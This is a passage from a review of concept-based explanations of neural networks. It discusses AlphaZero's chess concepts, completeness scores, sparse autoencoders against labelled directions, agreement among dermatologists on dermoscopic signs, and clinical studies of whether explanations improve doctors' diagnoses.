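v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

which predicts AlphaZero's value for a position from a list of concepts c. This is a surrogate model with expert features as inputs. When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the values in chess textbooks after 128,000 training steps. With six of Stockfish's terms, material had a significant weight by 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, mobility and threats became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000, around the time that the probes began to read these concepts well.

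Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He attributed the 16,000-step version's defeats to its crude sense of material, and the 32,000-step version's defeats mainly to misjudgements of king safety. This agrees with the order of these concepts in the surrogate, but neither result comes from changing a concept inside the network. The surrogate's weights also do not measure how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the concepts explain.

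### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure for this. Completeness is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that can be recovered from the concept scores alone:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model accuracy − chance)

To calculate completeness, the analyst computes the concept scores from a layer's activations, trains a small network to rebuild the activations from those scores, and passes the rebuilt activations through the remaining layers. If the original model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the model is right 70% of the time with the rebuilt activations, completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

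A list of valid features can have low completeness. Suppose a network adds up 100 independent, normally distributed features and outputs whether the sum is positive, which is always the right answer. An analyst has identified ten of them. The network encodes and uses all ten, and each has a TCAV score of 1. But the sum of these ten has the same sign as the full sum only about 60% of the time:

½ + arcsin(√(10/100)) / π ≈ 0.60

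Completeness is therefore (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the ten features leave four fifths of the above-chance accuracy unexplained. Yeh and colleagues warn of this situation, in which ten concepts have high TCAV scores but are not enough to understand the predictions.

The gap can be larger when features interact. In the rook and queen example, knowing only the rook's file gives 50% accuracy and a completeness of 0, while knowing both files gives a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues describe a version with any number of features in which leaving out just one reduces completeness from 1 to 0.

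Yeh and colleagues also built a method that searches for directions with high completeness. For a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy, four directions reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of them responded mostly to negative phrases and two to positive ones. They then appended five typical phrases for one concept to every test review. The average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for the most negative concept and rose to 0.678 for the most positive. This supports the claim that the classifier responds to such phrases, which completeness alone could not establish.

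High completeness, like high accuracy in the concept bottleneck experiments, does not show that concepts mean what their names suggest. The completeness formula also measures accuracy on the true labels, not fidelity to the network.

McGrath and colleagues report weights for their chess concepts but no completeness score. Their other results suggest that the list of concepts is far from complete. Most probe scores stop rising halfway through the network, and the researchers infer that the later blocks select moves or compute features outside the list. They also split the activations of each block into 36 recurring patterns without using any chess concepts. Some were recognisable, such as the number of enemy pieces that can move to each square, but most of those in later blocks remained unexplained.

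### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. A concept is a direction v in one layer's activations for which

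v·a⁺ₜ ≥ v·a⁻ₜ at every step t

where a⁺ₜ and a⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, the method takes the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. (As printed, a vector of zeros would qualify, so the actual calculation presumably requires a minimum difference.) The inequalities can also point the other way, for plans that avoid something.

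Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

1. Teachability. They collected positions that exemplify the concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. A useful concept should improve the student more than training on random positions does. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
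2. Novelty. They extracted the main directions from the activations for AlphaZero's games, and did the same for grandmasters' games. They then rebuilt v from the first k directions of each set. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates pass both filters. The novelty filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, not that it is absent from human games. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the errors are 0.8 for the human direction and 0.6 for AlphaZero's, so v passes even though part of it lies along the human direction. The filter also doesn't test whether grandmasters know an idea but rarely get to play it.

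Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

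| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. The fourth player's reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

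The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant at the 5% level, but a test that counts only improvements and declines gives p = 0.11. If each player were equally likely to improve or decline, all four would improve one time in sixteen.

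The study also had no control group. The student program had to learn more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves, although they think this less likely for such experienced players. The puzzles were also ordered at random, so the later ones may have been easier by chance.

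In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to g5, provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3. The weakness later lets White sacrifice the queen for long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines it with other ideas. The player tested on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

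Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. So even a concept that someone has learned may not yet be usable as an expert feature, because nobody can yet define it or measure it in a new position without AlphaZero. Neither filter tested whether changing the activations along v would make AlphaZero choose a different move.

### Finding concepts in images

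For image networks, several methods find concepts without a labelled list. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, enlarges each segment to full image size, fills the empty area with a neutral value and runs the result through the network. It then groups the segments by their activations, and each group is a concept. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) points out several weaknesses in ACE: the neutral filling can distort the activations, a segment can belong to only one group, and discarding outliers may lose information.

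CRAFT uses ordinary rectangular crops and factorises their activations instead of grouping them:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a crop. For example, if two concepts have the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), a crop with activations (2, 3, 1) contains two units of the first and one of the second. Clustering would have to assign the crop to just one group. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, which can split the concept into simpler parts.

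CRAFT estimates a concept's importance with its total Sobol index, which measures how much of the output's variation involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. Unlike the derivative in TCAV, this index can detect interactions. In the rook and queen example, each piece's file has a total index of 1, although neither file predicts the attack on its own.

In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a network mistakes an astronaut on the moon for a shovel. The two concepts that most influenced the prediction look like dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling. An analyst would be very unlikely to list ski pants as a concept for shovels. CRAFT did significantly better than earlier methods in two of three scenarios testing whether explanations help people predict a network's output.

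Automatic methods do not all find the same concepts. Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the labels. Participants looked at example patches for each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. On average, they identified all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method, just under four with ordinary clustering and principal component analysis, and only three with ACE.

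### Sparse autoencoders and labelled directions

Language models encode far more concepts than a factorisation with a few dozen directions can separate, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoders address this by splitting activations into a large number of directions that are each rarely active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common form:

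z = encoder(a), â = decoder(z), loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the activations a, and the second pushes most of the features zᵢ to zero for any one input. There are usually many more features than activations. With two activations, for instance, three directions at 120 degrees to one another can represent three concepts, as long as only one is present at a time.

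Researchers do not specify what the autoencoder's features should mean. Afterwards, a language model usually compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that do not, and writes a label. A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic increased its activation, their chatbot mentioned the bridge in most answers.

The alternative is to start with labelled examples, as TCAV does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on two versions of the language model Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each task. The detection task tested whether a method could recognise a concept in a text. Methods based on labelled examples did best, particularly the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, calculated from 144 examples. The steering task tested whether a method could make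 the model work the concept into a fluent and relevant answer. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by training the model further. Autoencoders did worse than the difference in averages on both tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar result on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Peng and colleagues argue that this is because a reconstruction cannot contain more information about the text than the original activations.

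The loss of information may be small, though. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, from the eighth layer of a speech model onwards, probes for laughter, emotion and accent worked almost as well on autoencoder features as on activations. But the probes on activations were nearly perfect, so these tasks were too easy to show much difference. Some accents also came from a single speaker, so the probes may have detected that speaker's voice rather than the accent.

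Bad labels explain part of the autoencoders' poor results. The concepts in *AxBench* came from labels that language models had written for autoencoder features, and a feature with the wrong label will fail even if it represents something else well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features with the tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They tagged a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts about baseball and in most of those posts. Steering with these features worked almost as well as a standard form of further training, but less well than prompting. The comparison somewhat favours autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen excluded features with little effect on the output, kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and chose the steering strength separately for each match. An expert who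 wants to steer with a particular concept may find no feature that matches it well.

The difference between detecting a concept and steering with it roughly matches the difference between a network encoding the concept and using it. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) notes that success at detecting a concept does not necessarily predict success at steering with it.

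Autoencoders once had a clear advantage in scale because they produce thousands of features without labelled examples. *From Stories to Features* (2026) narrows that gap by computing labelled directions for 1,036 concepts, each from stories that express the concept and stories that express its opposite. Labels can also guide an autoencoder's training. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), ordinary autoencoders reconstructed activations well, but autoencoders trained with a known list of concepts learned features that matched the list more closely.

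Peng and colleagues argue that the poor results are limited to tasks such as detection and steering, where the researcher names the concept in advance and many other methods work well. Autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers. In medicine, they could suggest unknown predictors of disease or spurious correlations in an existing model. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explores this use in chess by applying sparse decomposition to a successor of AlphaZero.

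Poor results on known concepts do not show that autoencoders are good at discovery, though this division of labour is plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights stayed random. When classifiers could use five features per concept, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% lower. Much of a classifier's success may therefore come from having many directions to choose from. Automatic discovery also missed most of the hospital tags planted in the X-ray experiments, so failing to find a hidden shortcut does not prove that a network has none.

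Completeness can help decide whether it is worth searching for more features. If the cardiologists' three heartbeat features recovered nearly all of the network's above-chance accuracy in detecting premature contractions, an autoencoder would have little left to find. If they recovered half, the autoencoder's features might account for the rest. A cardiologist would still have to recognise what each of those features represents in the trace, and someone would have to change it and check whether the diagnosis changes.

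## Doctors as users: agreement on the features and effect on their decisions

An explanation such as "melanoma, because of a blue-white veil" helps only if doctors agree on what counts as a blue-white veil and make better decisions after reading the explanation. Most of the evidence on both points comes from dermatology.

### Whether dermatologists see the same features

In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists examined 200 dermoscopic images, about half of them melanomas. The table gives some of the results as Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people.

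| Feature | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 |
| Asymmetry of structure, yes or no | 0.49 |
| Three or more colours | 0.46 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 |
| Asymmetry of structure, number of axes | 0.36 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 |

The five dermatologists agreed less on the number of axes of asymmetry, which the ABCD rule uses, than on whether a lesion was asymmetric at all. A difference of one axis changes a lesion's total score by 1.3 points. Shiny white streaks look like a better feature, because the dermatologists agreed on them most and, according to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, shiny white structures are highly specific for melanoma.

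Doctors agree more readily on a diagnosis than on the signs that support it. At the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy, 40 experienced dermoscopists assessed 108 lesions over the internet. Their agreement on the diagnosis was fair to good with each of four methods, including the ABCD rule, but their agreement on most individual criteria was poor. Two doctors can therefore both recognise a melanoma but give different reasons, so an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

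Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024) tested agreement under favourable conditions in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*. They asked leading experts for images that showed one of 31 features beyond doubt. Twenty experts then annotated 248 of these images, with five experts per image. Even so, Fleiss' kappa exceeded 0.4 for only two features, although agreement was excellent for eight by another measure, Gwet's AC. The two measures differed widely for peppering, a scatter of fine grey dots, with a Gwet's AC of 0.91 and a kappa of −0.04.

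Both measures use the formula (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), but they estimate chance agreement differently. If the experts mark a feature as present in a share p of their readings, then

Fleiss' kappa: Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)²

Gwet's AC: Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

For peppering, Pₒ was 0.92, and the published values correspond to p = 0.96. Chance agreement is then 0.923 by the first formula and 0.077 by the second, so all of the observed agreement counts as chance under kappa and hardly any does under Gwet's AC. The underlying problem is that nearly all of the images contained peppering, so they cannot be used to test whether experts would also agree that an ordinary lesion lacks it.

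*Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* reports a similar case in abnormal tissue from the lining of the mouth. In 91% of cases, readers agreed completely on whether the cell nuclei were unusually dark, compared with 49% in an earlier study. Kappa was almost the same in both studies, at 0.33 and 0.32, but Gwet's AC was 0.94 in the newer study and 0.32 in the earlier one. Reports of agreement on an expert feature should therefore also include the raw agreement and the share of positive cases. Across the six features in the newer study, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.50, about as low as in dermatology.

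Liopyris and colleagues also divided each image into about 1,000 small patches and asked the experts to mark where they saw each feature. Of the patches that anyone had marked as showing a typical pigment network, 36% were marked by all five experts. For a blue-white veil the figure was 11%, and for ten features it was zero. In 31 cases, one expert marked irregular globules, a sign of melanoma, in much the same place where another marked regular globules, a sign of a harmless mole. Merging related features improves agreement, and all the experts agreed on the presence of a pigment network of some kind. But the merged category no longer separates typical networks from atypical ones, the distinction that matters for the diagnosis.

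### What noisy labels hide

Suppose a network reports melanoma exactly when a lesion has a blue-white veil, and half of the lesions have one. Two dermatologists label the veil, and each makes random mistakes on a share e of the lesions. The kappa between them is

κ = (1 − 2e)²

A kappa of 0.36, close to the measured 0.35, therefore means e = 0.2. An explanation that identified the veil perfectly would match one dermatologist's labels on only 80% of the lesions, with a kappa of 1 − 2e = 0.6. An analyst could not tell from this score whether the explanation or the dermatologist was wrong about the other 20%.

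A majority vote of three such dermatologists is right 89.6% of the time, and a vote of five 94.2%, which raises the highest possible kappa to 0.79 and 0.88, respectively. These figures hold only if the dermatologists' mistakes are independent. If all five overlook faint veils, for example, they will agree on the wrong label.

Noise in the labels can also give too much weight to the wrong feature. Suppose that the lesion's size, which software measures exactly, correlates at 0.7 with the true presence of a veil, and that the network ignores size. If an analyst fits a linear surrogate to the network's output using size and one dermatologist's veil labels, the standardised weights are 0.37 for the veil and 0.54 for size. Size gets the larger weight because it indicates the true veil better than the noisy label does. Tests that condition on a confounder have the same weakness because conditioning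 on a badly measured variable removes only part of its influence.

### Diagnosing melanoma with and without explanations

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations in dermatologists' terms on a large group of clinicians. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the diagnoses, had marked signs such as grey patterns and white lines on 3,611 images of moles and melanomas. A network learned to recognise these signs and reported melanoma if it found at least two. The network's diagnosis was based on these signs by design, so there was no need to check whether it used them. The study is therefore evidence about the form of an explanation, not about post-hoc methods, which explain networks trained without such annotations.

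The 116 clinicians who finished the study diagnosed the same 15 images in three rounds at least two weeks apart, though seven of them missed the first round. They worked alone in the first round, with the network's diagnosis in the second, and with both its diagnosis and its explanation in the third. The explanation named the signs and outlined them in the image. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that the clinicians identified correctly.

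| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the network's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the network | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the network was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The network's diagnosis raised the doctors' accuracy by about six percentage points, but adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.34). The explanation did significantly raise their confidence and trust. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12.25% and 17.52%, but both average ratings rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3% to 4%. Chanda and colleagues probably averaged the percentage changes of individual ratings, which gives increases more weight than decreases. A rating that rises from 2 to 4 counts as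 +100% and one that falls from 4 to 2 as −50%, so the two average +25% even though the mean rating is still 3.

With explanations, clinicians agreed with the network's wrong diagnoses 4.8 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). Because the interval includes zero, the study does not show that explanations made clinicians follow the network's errors more often, but it does not rule out a considerable effect.

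*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a study in which clinicians estimated gestational age in three stages. Their confidence increased from stage to stage, but explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their self-reported trust in it. The paper also raises the possibility that practice accounts for some of the added confidence, since everyone saw the explanations last.

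In the first round of the melanoma study, the clinicians also chose the signs behind their own diagnoses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the choices of two clinicians who saw the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, and those of a clinician and the network by 0.27. The network's choices therefore matched the clinicians' about as little as the clinicians' matched one another's, though Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment. Part of the mismatch came from a single annotator, who had chosen "melanoma simulator", a mole that resembles a melanoma, for most of the moles. This became the network's most common explanation for moles, and many of the clinicians did not accept it.

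A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement in accuracy. In this study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each with the help of a more accurate version of the network. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the network's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). The gain is less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. This time the display showed only the explanation in which the network was most confident, which may have made it easier to use. The dermatologists also didn't have to rate their confidence or trust. But they again saw the explanations in the later round, for images they had already diagnosed, so a second look may have contributed to the gain.

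The benefit may depend on the user. In the 2024 study, the clinicians with the most experience in dermoscopy gained the most from explanations, though the follow-up found no relation between years of experience and benefit. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites an analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists detected 85.7% of melanomas and primary care physicians 49.5%. A physician who has trouble recognising melanomas may also be unable to check whether a sign in the explanation is there.

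### Concepts, heatmaps and misplaced trust

Heatmaps, or saliency maps laid over the image, remain common. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers that explain skin cancer classifiers. Seventeen used image-based explanations, most often Grad-CAM heatmaps, and eight used concepts familiar to dermatologists.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several of them, explanations through concepts or example images were associated with better opinions of the system and better objective results. Heatmaps and similar methods more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. This favours expert features, but Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically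 fragile, and the studies differ in their tasks and models as well as their explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a less favourable result for examples. Radiologists became more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with prototypes, and were largely unaware that the explanations had influenced them.

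Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concepts and saliency maps in one experiment. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images with the help of a model. The model first predicts concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", then derives the diagnosis from them. The doctors could move a slider to change a concept and see whether the diagnosis changed. The group that also saw saliency maps made only 11 of the 93 slider changes. The maps may have drawn attention away from the sliders, but only seven doctors used the sliders, so one or two keen users could explain the difference. No group saw maps alone, so the experiment cannot show which kind of explanation is better.

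Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Overall, concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's without significantly improving their accuracy. Using the sliders often increased trust, but this trust was sometimes misplaced. A doctor who always followed the model would have got three of the ten skin images wrong.

Other studies found that doctors accept wrong diagnoses that come with explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box around the abnormality combined with a written report as the best kind of explanation. Across all the kinds tested, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased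 model with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations may not have caused this drop. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes what is apparently the same study as showing that explanations did not offset the harm done by the biased model.

Explanations do not always produce trust. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports that seven radiologists found saliency maps too broad and generic, and five of them fully distrusted the model. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells. When they saw only the model's prediction and an uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the source of the uncertainty then lowered their confidence in wrong predictions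 and raised it in correct ones. Five people are too few to establish the effect, but explaining why a model may be wrong seems a more promising safeguard than only supporting its answer.

Greater trust is weak evidence in favour of any particular kind of explanation. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, three quite different kinds all increased clinicians' trust in a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate.

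### How many concepts people can use

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested 125 people on everyday scenes. Participants saw a photograph and a list of concepts, and ticked the concepts that were present. The computer used their answers to calculate a score for each of four scene types, and participants then guessed which type a network had chosen. A separate group saw example images for each scene type instead of concepts.

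| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the network's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The predictions for the concept groups are the scene types with the highest scores. With more than eight concepts, participants took longer and overlooked more, and their predictions were no better. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32, based on participants' preferences rather than their performance. When participants could choose explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

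The participants were members of the public with little knowledge of machine learning, and doctors may manage longer lists of signs they use every day. Still, the three heartbeat features are well within the limit, the 20 heart scan features are close to it, and the 474 radiomic features for breast ultrasound are far beyond it.

### Explanations that depend on the labelled images

The same paper shows that an explanation can change when the analyst uses a different set of labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two public collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They fitted a simple surrogate that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts. For hockey arenas, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For cornfields, the top concepts with Pascal were tire, sky and dog.

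Concept activation vectors also differed between the collections. For 32 concepts that occur in both, the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only 0.078, so they were nearly at right angles. Both vectors usually recognised the concept well in their own collection, so high accuracy did not show that a vector was the only possible direction, or the right one. One likely reason is that the collections differ in content, since dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data.

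They also question whether networks use the concepts at all, because many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale adjusted for how common each label is, a classifier scored 43.3 for bathrooms but 39.9 for toilets and 18.8 for showers. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it may not be using toilets to recognise bathrooms. This is a reason for suspicion rather than proof, since several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable decision. For example, five dermatologists who are each right 80% of the time reach 94.2% by majority vote.

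Medical image collections limit which features can be chosen, because many concepts have few examples. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) uses SkinCon, in which dermatologists described 3,230 skin images with 48 concepts. Only 22 of these concepts have more than 50 positive examples. The collection includes 424 images of dark skin, or 242 without near-duplicates. A concept that appears in 5% of those 242 images would have about 12 examples, too few to check whether its vector means the same on dark skin as on light skin.

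### The cost of labels and machine-made substitutes

For the 2024 melanoma study, one dermatologist annotated all 3,611 images, and each of the other 13 annotated 200 to 300 lesions. Chanda and colleagues told the clinicians in the first round to allow up to 30 minutes for 15 images, or two minutes each. At that speed, the annotations would have taken 200 to 250 hours of specialists' time. Most lesions received two opinions, so a majority vote could not settle disagreements. Experts may also not finish the work. Liopyris and colleagues excluded one of their five sets of images because only three of its five experts completed it.

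Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could supply labels far more cheaply. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses one to describe signs in photographs of the retina, and tests whether the resulting explanations stay reliable when the images change in controlled ways. Explanations need this stability, but it does not show that doctors would agree with them, because a model could mislabel every bright reflection as a lesion and still be stable.

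Measuring that agreement requires images labelled by several specialists, and the natural benchmark is how well the specialists agree with one another. If two dermatologists have a kappa of 0.36 for a blue-white veil, a model that reaches 0.36 with each of them does as well as a third dermatologist, provided its mistakes are independent of theirs. But a model's mistakes are often systematic, and in the earlier experiment with images of simple shapes, systematic labelling mistakes did far more damage than random ones. Collecting votes from more dermatologists can cancel random mistakes, but asking the same model repeatedly would mostly reproduce its systematic ones.
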